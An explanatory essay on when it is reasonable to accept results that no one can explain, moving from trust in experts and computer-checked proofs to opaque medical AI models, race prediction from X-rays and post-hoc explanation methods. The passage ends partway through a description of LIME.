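# Accepting a result without knowing why it holds, and accepting one that no one can explain

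## Not knowing why, and no one knowing why

People accept many results that they cannot explain, such as that a drug works, a theorem holds or a scan shows a tumour. Usually someone else can explain them, but no one can explain why some drugs work or why many machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. The disagreement affects patients, who may take a drug or have an operation because of such a result.

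A woman with diabetes injects insulin every day. She knows that it lowers her blood sugar, because her doctor told her so and her meter shows it, but she doesn't know how. Her doctor can explain that insulin binds to receptors on muscle and fat cells, which then move glucose transporters to their surface and take in more sugar. Insulin also makes the liver release less sugar. If the doctor has forgotten the details, a physiologist will know them.

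Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a different patient. He is seriously ill, and his doctor types his symptoms into a computer. An AI model recommends exploratory surgery to find out what is wrong. He asks how the model reached that recommendation. The doctor doesn't know, and neither does anyone else, since even the designers cannot fully explain how the model gets from a patient's details to a recommendation. She does know that the model is at least as accurate as the best doctors. Lim and colleagues expect the patient to find this unsettling, and they note that many ethicists think something has gone wrong.

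The woman on insulin may know as little about her treatment as the man knows about his, so whatever has gone wrong in his case, it is not his own ignorance. Both rely on a doctor's word, and both doctors may have good evidence. The difference is whether anyone can explain why the treatment works.

A result is *explained* if someone can say why it holds, even if the person who accepts it cannot. It is *unexplained* if no one can currently say why. For example, the finding that insulin lowers blood sugar is explained, while the conclusion that the man in the doctor's office should have surgery is currently unexplained.

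In these definitions, "someone" means actual people. Writers often remark that "the medical community understands" a disease, but *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* argues that such remarks are loose talk about how a community helps its members understand. On that view, at least one person must know the explanation, or several people must know parts of it that they could put together. An explanation still counts if it is secret, since a company that hides how its software works has staff who know. It also counts if a specialist can follow it but a layperson cannot. "At present" allows for an explanation to be found later, as when researchers worked out how aspirin acts long after doctors began to prescribe it.

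Why a model recommended a treatment and why that treatment is right are separate questions, and answering one may leave the other open. If a radiologist looks at the man's scan again and finds a blockage that everyone had missed, she can say why he needs surgery, but she has learned nothing about the software. Lim and colleagues discuss an imagined patient called Hal, for whom a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because he likes to play badminton. Hal knows that badminton affected the recommendation, but he doesn't know why it should bear on chemotherapy, or whether the connection reflects a quirk in the data.

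People seem to feel they understand something better when they believe someone else understands it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them, and asked volunteers to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the figures. In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average was 2.42 when volunteers read that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they read that scientists did not. A second experiment, with 106 people, added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept their knowledge secret. The averages were 1.93 for open knowledge, 1.77 for secret knowledge and 1.63 for none, and Sloman and Rabb concluded that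 secret knowledge does not produce the effect. Two further experiments made it less likely that volunteers were giving in to social pressure or mistaking a description for an explanation. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan ran a version in China, reported in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, and again got the predicted result.

The effect is small, the ratings are low throughout, and nobody in these studies had to decide anything. Still, the studies give us a reason to be cautious about trusting our unease over the surgery case. Some of the comfort of the insulin case may come from feeling that we understand it because other people do, and that feeling is no evidence that insulin works. If a result is safer to accept when some people can explain it, that must be because of something those people can do.

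### Accepting and believing

*Acceptance* means treating a result as settled enough to reason and act on, whether or not one feels sure of it. Philosophers distinguish it from belief. On the usual view, people decide what to accept but don't choose what to believe, because they simply find themselves more or less convinced by the evidence.

The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of acceptance without belief and of belief without acceptance. A scientist may doubt that a theory is literally true and still accept it, in that she stops asking whether it is right and builds her research on it. A person about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not accept this until he has checked, because a fall would be so bad. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, adds a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts his innocence for the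 length of the trial. Drawing on the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman, Soter distinguishes acceptance from belief by saying that it is voluntary, implies no particular level of confidence, and can change from one setting to another. Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

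A medical decision seems more like a verdict than a belief. A patient has to sign the consent form or refuse, and he may sign while still doubtful. It would be odd to blame him for the doubt, since he can't stop doubting at will, but it is fair to ask whether he had good grounds to sign.

Moving from belief to acceptance can let in reasons that have nothing to do with whether a result is right. The lawyer, for example, accepts her client's innocence for professional reasons, whether or not he did it. If any useful purpose could justify acceptance, a hospital might justify accepting a model's outputs because the model is cheap. In medicine the purpose is to make the patient better, so a good reason to accept a result has to bear on whether the result is right. The ladder case also suggests that the more a person stands to lose, the more he should check before he treats the matter as closed,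 and a patient can lose a great deal in surgery.

### Knowing that and knowing why

A *justification* for believing a result is a reason to think that it is true, while an *explanation* is an account of why it is true. A positive pregnancy test is an excellent justification for believing that a woman is pregnant, but it doesn't explain why she is. Conversely, a neat story about how a drug should work explains nothing if the drug doesn't work.

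Aristotle already distinguishes understanding a fact from understanding the reason why in *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on proof and scientific knowledge. He gives the example of arguing that the planets are near because they do not twinkle, and whatever does not twinkle is near. Aristotle treats this as a sound proof of the fact, but it does not give the reason, since the planets' nearness is what causes them not to twinkle. Here the argument can be reversed, so that it starts from the nearness and explains the steady light. He adds that this is not always possible. In Jonathan Barnes's translation, "the fact is proved but the reason why is not" when the familiar sign and the underlying cause do not each imply the other.

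An accurate model's output is a sign that has gone along with the right answer in past cases, much as a planet's steady light is a sign that the planet is near. The model's recommendation can be a good reason to think that the man needs surgery, but it isn't what makes him need it, just as Jupiter's steady light isn't what makes Jupiter near.

Aristotle also saw that one person may know a fact and another the reason for it. He says that the physician's job is to know that circular wounds heal more slowly, and the geometer's is to know why. He does not explain the geometry, but his point is presumably that a wound closes from its edges and a circle has the least edge for its area. The physician is in the same position as the woman on insulin. He can treat the slow healing as settled, and he knows whom to ask if he wants the reason.

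A healer may have no geometer to ask. Aristotle comes close to this case in *Metaphysics*, when he compares experience with what he calls art, meaning skill that includes a grasp of causes. Someone with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain illness, while someone with art judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. Later writers call the healer who has only experience an *empiric*. Aristotle says that in practice such people succeed even better than those who have theory without experience, because a doctor treats a particular person, such as Callias, rather than mankind in general, and a man who knows the theory but not the individual will often fail to cure him.

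Aristotle still counts those who know the cause as wiser, partly because they can teach and people with only experience cannot. He does concede that a person can act well on the fact without knowing the reason, and a defender of an opaque model needs that concession. But he should not be read as defending such models himself, because he compares experience alone with theory alone, and a doctor with both might do better than a doctor with either.

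Decisions need their own justification, separate from that of beliefs. Lim and colleagues take up a distinction between the explanation of a decision, which tells how someone came to make it, and its normative justification, which gives the considerations that make it right. They imagine an employee who, out of dislike, reports a colleague for stealing office supplies. The report is justified because stealing is wrong, but that consideration played no part in the employee's thinking. Similarly, there might be excellent reasons to operate on the man in the doctor's office, none of which helped produce the model's output. Conversely, the model could be right about what is wrong with him and an operation could still be the wrong choice, if he would rather live with the illness than have surgery.

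### How people test a model or a treatment

If no one can explain a model's result, the case for accepting it has to come from tests. Knowing roughly how such a model is built makes it easier to see what those tests can show.

Its designers start with a formula that has many adjustable values, called weights. They collect past cases with known answers, called labels, such as scans from patients whose biopsies did or did not find cancer. A computer runs each scan through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times until the outputs match the labels closely. No one has to write a rule such as "a ragged edge suggests cancer". The designers can describe this whole procedure and print out every weight, and still be unable to say why those weights produce a particular answer for a particular scan.

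A model may fit the cases it started from and do badly on others, so testers try it on labelled cases it was not fitted to. Two figures summarize its performance on a yes-or-no question. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. A model that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so either figure alone is of little use for judging a model.

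What a patient most wants to know is the chance that a flag is right, and that depends on how common the disease is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a hospital where 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model flags 90 of them and also 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its flags are correct. In a hospital where only 10 out of 1,000 have it, the same model flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so about one flag in twelve is correct. When the doctor says that her model is very accurate, the man still does not know how likely a surgeon is to find anything.

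Both figures measure agreement with the labels, not whether patients fare better because of the model. The best way to find that out, for a model or a drug, is a *randomised trial*. Researchers assign patients by chance to the new treatment or the usual one, then compare how they do. The groups should then be alike on average in age, severity of illness, and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If one group does clearly better, the treatment is very probably the cause. To test a model, researchers can let chance decide which patients' doctors see its output.

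A trial of this kind supports a claim about cause and effect, which the record of Aristotle's empiric could not, but it does not require anyone to know how the treatment works. Lim and colleagues similarly argue that we can check a model's reliability and fairness without knowing how it works, by comparing a large enough set of its outputs with existing data. But they think accuracy alone does not resolve worries about accountability and informed consent.

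So the man's doctor could have a justification that doesn't depend on an explanation. People still disagree about whether the absence of any explanation removes a justification, weakens it, or only changes its kind. One might hold that a record of success justifies nothing unless somebody can explain it. Or one might see an explanation as an extra check that helps catch cases where the record misleads, so that a doctor without one needs more testing or should claim less. Or one might say that tests provided the justification all along, for insulin as much as for the model.

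## Accepting a well-established fact that others can explain

The woman on insulin can see on her meter that it lowers her blood sugar, but not that keeping her blood sugar down for twenty years will protect her eyes and kidneys, which is much of the reason for dosing so carefully. She believes this because her doctor told her. She has never seen the studies and would probably struggle to judge them.

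The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a belief like hers can be perfectly rational. He starts from his own case. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat comes from premature contractions, yet he has no evidence of his own for either. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. His argument runs as follows, where *p* stands for the claim in question:

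1. An expert has good reasons to believe *p*, in the form of evidence.
2. A layperson does not have that evidence.
3. The layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe *p*.
4. Therefore the layperson has good reasons to believe *p*.

The woman's reasons are about her doctor, who has a medical degree, sees many patients with diabetes and has no obvious motive to mislead her. Hardwig supposes that the layperson hasn't done the research, might never be able to do it, can't judge how good it is and may not understand it. He still thinks the conclusion follows. If it didn't, he says, many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. As such a society learned more, each member could hold a smaller share of the evidence, so people would become less rational. Hardwig finds that too paradoxical to accept.

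This shows that rejecting the conclusion has unwelcome consequences, but it doesn't show how one person's reasons can support another person's belief. Kappel (2014) points out in *Believing on Trust* that nobody can know something false, so if the woman knows that her doctor knows *p*, she can infer that *p* is true. Her doctor's having good reasons for *p* is weaker support, because people sometimes have good reasons for false beliefs. If she is 90% sure that her doctor has good evidence, and 95% of claims with such evidence are true, she can be at least 85.5% confident in *p* (0.90 × 0.95). If the doctor is relying on a specialist, the woman has to allow for one more possible error.

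Philosophers call the woman's position *epistemic dependence*, meaning that she has good reason to believe something only because others have the evidence for it. Hardwig also argues that her reasons aren't themselves evidence for what she believes. He points out that the case for controlling blood sugar gets no stronger when she learns that her doctor has read the studies, and that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence itself. Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. He seems right about the woman, who has more to go on after talking to her doctor than before. But whether or not her reasons count as evidence, they depend on the doctor's, as Hardwig notes.

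### When no expert has all the evidence

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles when it hits hydrogen. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 more collecting data. Five groups in different places went through millions of photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

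Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knows it and no single member does. He suspects people will find the second easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence and understand it.

People can divide up an explanation in the same way. For example, a chemist might know how a drug blocks an enzyme, and a cardiologist might know why blocking it lowers blood pressure.

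### Whether such trust is blind

One might object that if the woman can't judge her doctor's reasons, she is trusting blindly, and blind trust can't justify a belief. Hardwig invited this objection in a second paper (1991) by calling such trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, complains that the word "blind" seems to imply that a layperson can't be justified in trusting an expert.

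Hardwig accepted this blindness and argued that the alternatives are worse. According to Kappel, anyone who denies that knowledge can be blind in this way has three options. They can say that nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person to master, that a person may know something while ignoring most of the best evidence for it, or that only groups know such things. Hardwig found the first two implausible and left the third aside for the sake of argument.

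Hardwig had already argued in 1985 against the suggestion that a responsible person should read up on a subject and decide for herself. She could do this for a few subjects, but if she tried it for all of them, he says, she would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". He thinks a patient may raise objections but has to let the doctor judge whether they are good. She may still refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the doctor is lying, biased or covering for a colleague.

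So a patient who can't see the evidence may still be able to see something about the doctor. Hardwig doubts she can see much. He says that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that if she asks other doctors, she is still relying on experts. His reply to the objection shows that we can't do without trust, but it gives her little help in deciding whom to trust.

### What a layperson can check

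Goldman takes up that question for a layperson facing two experts who disagree. Suppose the woman's doctor wants her to add a new drug and a second doctor advises against it. She can't settle the matter by weighing the research, but she can look at the doctors' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records.

She can start by listening to both *arguments*. She won't be able to tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but she may notice that one doctor has an answer to every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a fair sign of greater expertise, but it is easy to fake, because a practised speaker can sound well informed. Asking for more detail may not help. A Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, observes that when an expert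 gives enough detail to make a strong case, a novice is unlikely to recognise it as one. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, adds that a patient would need training much like the doctor's to follow the reasoning completely.

*Agreement* among experts seems more promising, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose that a doctor recommends the drug 90% of the time when it would help a patient and 30% of the time when it wouldn't, and that the woman starts out thinking the chances are even. One recommendation raises the chance that the drug would help her to 75%, or odds of three to one. A second recommendation, from an equally good doctor who judges the case independently, raises it to 90%, or nine to one. If the second doctor just repeats what the first one says, he would have agreed whether or not the drug helped, and she should stay at 75%. Goldman proves that another opinion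 adds nothing if its holder is just as likely to go along with the first expert when that expert is wrong as when he is right, so a guru with a thousand devoted followers still counts as one opinion. Doctors think more independently than such followers, but many have read the same guideline, and a patient can rarely tell which of them thought the matter through.

The woman might look at *credentials* next, such as degrees, licences and hospital posts. These are another form of agreement. A medical school gives degrees to students who have mastered its methods and accepted what it regards as the basic facts. If the school is wrong about those facts, its graduates will be wrong too, despite their degrees.

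*Interests* are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap might come from companies funding work on their more promising drugs, but it is large enough that a patient has reason to ask who pays her doctor. This check fails when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias and an outsider has no unbiased expert for comparison.

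Goldman thinks that *track records* may be the best guide of all. To score an expert's past answers, though, the woman would have to know the right answers, and then she would hardly need the expert. Goldman answers that some claims are hard to judge when an expert makes them but easy to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. In the same way, a patient can see whether she got better after a treatment, but not whether she would have got better without it, which is why researchers run trials. She also can't usually get her doctor's results with other patients, just as a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Once somebody has verified a few experts, though, those experts' judgements of other experts and of their own students are worth more.

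Only one of these checks, the arguments, involves hearing an explanation. The woman could make the others even if nobody knew how the drug worked. Some philosophers conclude that a good record is enough justification, and Ross thinks people may be able to rely on some opaque AI systems much as they rely on experts. This raises the question of what a patient gains from an explanation she will never hear.

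### What someone else's explanation adds

A cook in a seaside town has checked many times with a thermometer that water boils at 100 °C, but she doesn't know why it does. She boils her potatoes for 20 minutes because that has always worked. Then she takes a job in a mountain lodge at 3,000 m, where water boils at about 90 °C, and her potatoes are still hard after 20 minutes.

Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it. At sea level the air pressure is about 101 kilopascals, and water has to reach 100 °C to boil. At 3,000 m there is less air overhead, so the pressure is only about 70 kilopascals and water boils at 90 °C. Turning up the flame makes more steam but doesn't make the water hotter. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go about half as fast when the temperature drops by 10 °C, so the potatoes may need about 40 minutes.

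Someone who knows about pressure can tell the cook, before she leaves home, where the result stops holding. However often she boiled water in her own kitchen, she could not have learned that it boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, because the air pressure at home hardly varied.

An explanation also helps people detect errors. When the thermometer at the lodge reads 90 °C in boiling water, the cook will probably think it is broken. A physicist would tell her that it is working, but that the same reading in her kitchen at home would mean it was broken, because the weather there changes the boiling point by only about a degree.

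The physicist can also *answer challenges* better than the cook. Suppose a guest at the lodge says the textbooks are wrong because he has just seen water boil at 90 °C. The cook can only set her record against his observation. The physicist can explain why both are correct and predict that water will boil at about 95 °C halfway down the mountain.

Finally, people who have an explanation can *extend the result to new cases*. A typical pressure cooker keeps its contents about 100 kilopascals above the pressure outside. The pressure inside is therefore about 200 kilopascals at sea level, where the water in the cooker will boil at 120 °C, and about 170 at the lodge, where it will boil at 115 °C. The physicist can work this out from a table of vapour pressures before anyone has tested a pressure cooker at the lodge.

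People could get some of these benefits without an explanation. Hikers who knew nothing about pressure could use thermometers to list boiling points at different heights, and their list would be just as useful to the cook at the lodge. But it wouldn't help with the pressure cooker, and somebody would first have had to guess that height was worth recording, which a person who knew about pressure wouldn't need to do.

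Other people's understanding of boiling also doesn't help the cook unless one of them knows where she is going and warns her. If their explanation is wrong, she might be worse off than if they had none, because they would confidently warn her about the wrong thing.

The woman with diabetes gets the same kinds of help, though she may never learn the biochemistry behind it. Her doctor knows that working muscles take up sugar without extra insulin, and can warn her that her usual dose may be too strong on a day she goes for a long run. Her pharmacist knows that heat damages insulin. If a dose does nothing after the vial has spent a hot afternoon in the car, the pharmacist will suspect the vial before doubting that insulin works. Chemists who understood how insulin molecules clump together altered them to make versions that act faster.

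### Proofs that no one has read through

In mathematics, a proof can establish a result beyond reasonable doubt even if no one has a good explanation of it. We can use such results to see which of these benefits require an explanation.

The best-known case is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of counties. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error in it.

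Kenneth Appel and Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They imagined the smallest map that needs five colours and showed that it would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries. But it could not contain any of them, because replacing the arrangement with a simpler one would give a smaller map that still needed five colours. So no such map exists. But the list is long. *Proofs Versus Experiments* counts more than a thousand subcases, too many to work through in practice without a computer, and Appel and Haken themselves wrote that no one can check the proof without one.

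The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can confirm each step of a traditional proof by reasoning alone, but here they had to trust a program's output, which Tymoczko compared to filling a gap in an argument with the result of an experiment. Trust in a computer does rest on experience, as he said, but so does trust in a long proof written by hand. Mathematicians had trusted Kempe's handwritten proof, which turned out to be wrong. Most people who rely on a famous theorem have not gone through its proof, so they are in the position that Hardwig describes.

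Georges Gonthier later greatly reduced how much people have to take on trust. With Benjamin Werner's help, he rewrote the whole proof for a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. He published an account in 2008. Instead of Appel and Haken's programs, mathematicians now have to trust the small part of the proof assistant that applies the rules, the computer it runs on, and their own judgment that the formal statement expresses the four-colour theorem. They learned nothing new from this work about why four colours are enough.

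Checking a proof is different from understanding it. A proof is checked once a person or a program has confirmed that every step follows. It is understood once someone can explain what makes the theorem true, such as which idea is essential and what would go wrong without one of the assumptions. Mathematicians thought they understood Kempe's proof, but a careful check would have shown that it was wrong. The modern proof of the four-colour theorem has passed a complete check, but people understand it only in part. They know why the strategy works and can follow any single case, but nobody has a short reason that covers all the cases.

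Machine-written proofs further separate accepting a result from knowing why it holds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model devised the arguments and translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. People at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no unproved steps. If specialists confirm that the formal statements match the problems, they can accept the ten results before anyone has understood the proofs.

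They can't yet say the same of everything in OpenAI's next release. In October the company published 722 manuscripts, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error, which a proof assistant would have rejected, and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised fourteen others.

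A checked proof that no one understands still provides much of what an explanation would. Readers can tell from the theorem's statement which cases it covers, so they don't need an explanation to learn where it is safe to use. With a drug trial, somebody has to judge whether the next patient is enough like the ones who took part. The checking program also catches errors and gives anyone who doubts the theorem a reason to accept it, but it doesn't explain why four colours are enough on a flat map when some maps on a doughnut need seven.

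Extending the result is harder. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that some mathematicians question whether the AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to build on. Some evidence suggests that they can be. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company lists five later papers that it says grew out of that work. One of them shows that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers.

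## What it means that no one can explain a model's result

Mathematicians can accept a proof they don't understand when a program has checked every step. A doctor who uses an opaque model can look up how often it has been right, but she has no list of steps to check against medical knowledge. A model is *opaque* if no human, including its designers, can follow its path from input to output in terms that explain the output. People who say that no one can explain such a model's results could mean several things, because someone who asks "why?" about a model may be asking any of four questions.

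### Four questions about one model

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall. The model flags the X-ray of a woman who came in short of breath, and her doctor asks why.

She may want to know why the model gave this output for this patient, that is, what in the image raised the score, and how. She can't tell from a list of the model's calculations whether it was the edge of the lung or something else.

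She may want to know *how training produced this model*. The engineers know the procedure, but they can't explain why it produced these particular weights from those scans.

Or she may be asking *why the pattern the model uses holds in the body*. If the model responds to a thin line with no blood vessels beyond it, a radiologist can explain that the line is the edge of the lung, which has shrunk away from the chest wall and taken its vessels with it. But the model might respond to the plastic tube that doctors insert to drain the air around the lung. The tube and the collapsed lung occur together because doctors use the tube as treatment, so nothing about the lung itself explains that pattern.

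Finally, she may be asking *why the model is right as often as it is*. Suppose 100 patients in the test had collapsed lungs, and 80 of them had already been treated with a tube. The model flagged all 80, but only 8 of the 20 untreated patients. Its sensitivity was 88% overall, but only 40% among the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. Anyone can discover this by sorting the test cases by whether they show a tube, without following the model's calculations.

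So people might know a great deal about this model and still be unable to say why it flagged this woman.

### What makes a model opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009, writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Schmidt and Blatt, 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*). This opacity may be temporary, since she could study the process and learn the rest. Under Humphreys's stronger definition, a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she cannot know all of those elements.

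The word "all" makes this condition easy to satisfy. No physiologist knows every relevant detail of how insulin acts, but physiologists can still explain why it lowers blood sugar. Lim and colleagues also point out that relevance depends on what a person is trying to do. A model could therefore be essentially opaque to everyone even if a doctor had learned the one thing she needed to know about it, such as that it responds to tubes.

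Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its software secret, or the software may be readable only by people with special training. In both cases the output still counts as explained. The third source is a mismatch between calculations that involve a huge number of variables at once and the way people reason. A court could order a company to open its files, and a hospital could hire a programmer to read them, but neither would remove the mismatch. Lim and colleagues adopt a definition of this third kind of opacity under which it stays the same whatever resources a person brings to the task.

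The size of the calculation is part of the problem. ResNet-34, a common image model that is small by current standards, does about 3.6 billion multiplications to process one image. A person doing one per second without a break would need 114 years. She would get the same score as the computer but understand the reason for it no better than before.

Anders Søgaard separates *training opacity*, where experts can't say how the data led to the model's weights, from *inference opacity*, where they can't say why a given input leads to a given output. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) explain both in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. Training is hard to follow because tiny changes in the data, or in the order in which the computer processes the cases, can change the final model. Inference is hard to follow because a model has far more weights than anyone can keep in mind.

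A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. Suppose a computer searches 100,000 patient records and produces a checklist of five yes-or-no questions. The checklist is an *interpretable* model because anyone can see how it reaches an answer, but it may be impossible to explain why the search chose those five questions over another five that would have worked as well.

Limited memory can't be the whole reason for inference opacity. People can't memorise a telephone directory, but they understand how it works because one short rule covers all the entries. They have no short description that covers an opaque model's behaviour.

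### Recognising race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) report the best-known unexplained ability in medical AI. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists do not learn to do this, and most had assumed it was nearly impossible.

The main experiments used three sets of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, with Asian, Black and White as the categories. Gichoya and colleagues tested each model on images held back from its own set and then on the other two sets. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.91 for every group, even on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images.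 Models for chest CT scans reached 0.87 and 0.90 on outside data. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81, but *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reported 0.95.

The models may have been picking up an ordinary difference between the groups, such as body weight. Gichoya and colleagues therefore checked how well they could predict race from such differences without the image.

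| Information used | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

They also compared patients who were alike in these respects. Among people of similar body-mass index, the image models still scored 0.92 or more, and among people whose X-rays showed no disease they scored about 0.94 for Black and White patients and 0.91 for Asian patients. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, made little difference, though some bone may have remained. However, a model trained on data in which diseases were equally common in each group scored only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other checks suggest.

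Gichoya and colleagues next looked for the part of the image that revealed the patient's race. They divided X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one square barely reduced the models' performance, while models given only one square usually did almost as well as with the whole image. They shrank images to 4 by 4 pixels, and the models still did better than chance. They also filtered out everything except fine texture, until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the models still did well. They concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the result.

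Later researchers have explained parts of it. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, counted how many pixels of each shade of grey an image contained, ignoring their arrangement. The best model given only these counts reached an AUC of 0.77, so overall brightness carries part of the signal. Differences in how hospitals set up their machines don't seem to explain the rest, because models that saw full images reached 0.99 even when Burns and colleagues held the scanner model, voltage and exposure range fixed.

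Other settings do seem to matter. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work by William Lotter that found a large effect from the direction in which the X-ray was taken, which often depends on whether the patient could stand. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, took X-rays that a model had confidently labelled White or Asian and used software to describe how the two sets differed. Medical devices were prominent among the differences, including the position of an implanted tube's tip. Shen and colleagues conclude that models predict race largely from such non-biological cues. But their comparison doesn't show that the model relied on the tubes. To show that, someone would have to remove the tubes from the images and see whether the model's predictions changed.

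*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a 2023 paper, gets closer to such a test. It used generated images to find features that shift a model's prediction. When the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs, the model gave a lower probability that the patient was Black. A panel of experts suggested that this had to do with portable X-ray machines, then considered curvature of the spine, but either explanation would imply the opposite effect. The panel could not say why the position of the collarbones should be associated with race.

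The answer may also vary with the type of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) found that models predicting race from heart MRI relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* traced race prediction to known differences between the groups of patients, but those models did poorly at new hospitals, unlike the chest X-ray models. None of these studies fully explains the original result.

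A model trained to find disease doesn't necessarily use race, even though models can learn to recognise it. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use this ability in ways that lead to different health outcomes, although their study did not measure any. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose disease and found that its internal values predicted race with an AUC of only about 0.64. They also cite evidence that gaps in diagnosis between racial groups tend to disappear after researchers allow for age, sex and how common each disease is. However, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large general-purpose X-ray model encoded race much more strongly than radiologists could detect it, and missed disease more often in Black patients. This doesn't prove that encoding race caused the missed diagnoses, but a hospital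 can't assume that the problem is absent.

### How software explains a model after the fact

When a model is opaque, engineers often use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two common kinds are heat maps and local surrogate models.

To make a simple heat map, software runs a scan through the model and records the score, say 0.92 for a collapsed lung. It then calculates how much the score would change if any one pixel were slightly brighter. Calculus gives the answer for every pixel at once, so the software doesn't have to rerun the model for each. It then overlays the scan with colours that show the size of each pixel's effect.

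A bright patch over the side of the chest on a heat map shows a doctor where the score is sensitive, but not whether the model is responding to the edge of the lung or to a tube that crosses it. The map can also leave out what mattered most. Suppose the score reaches its maximum whenever a scan shows either a lung edge or a tube. If a scan shows both, making one of them slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so the map leaves both dark, even though they alone produced the score. Gichoya and colleagues found a similar limit. When they covered the areas that heat maps had marked as important for race, the models did worse but still scored at least 0.67.

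A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the opaque one for cases close to a particular patient. LIME, the best-known method, builds one as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the patient's data, each with small random changes.
2. It runs every copy through the opaque model and records the outputs.
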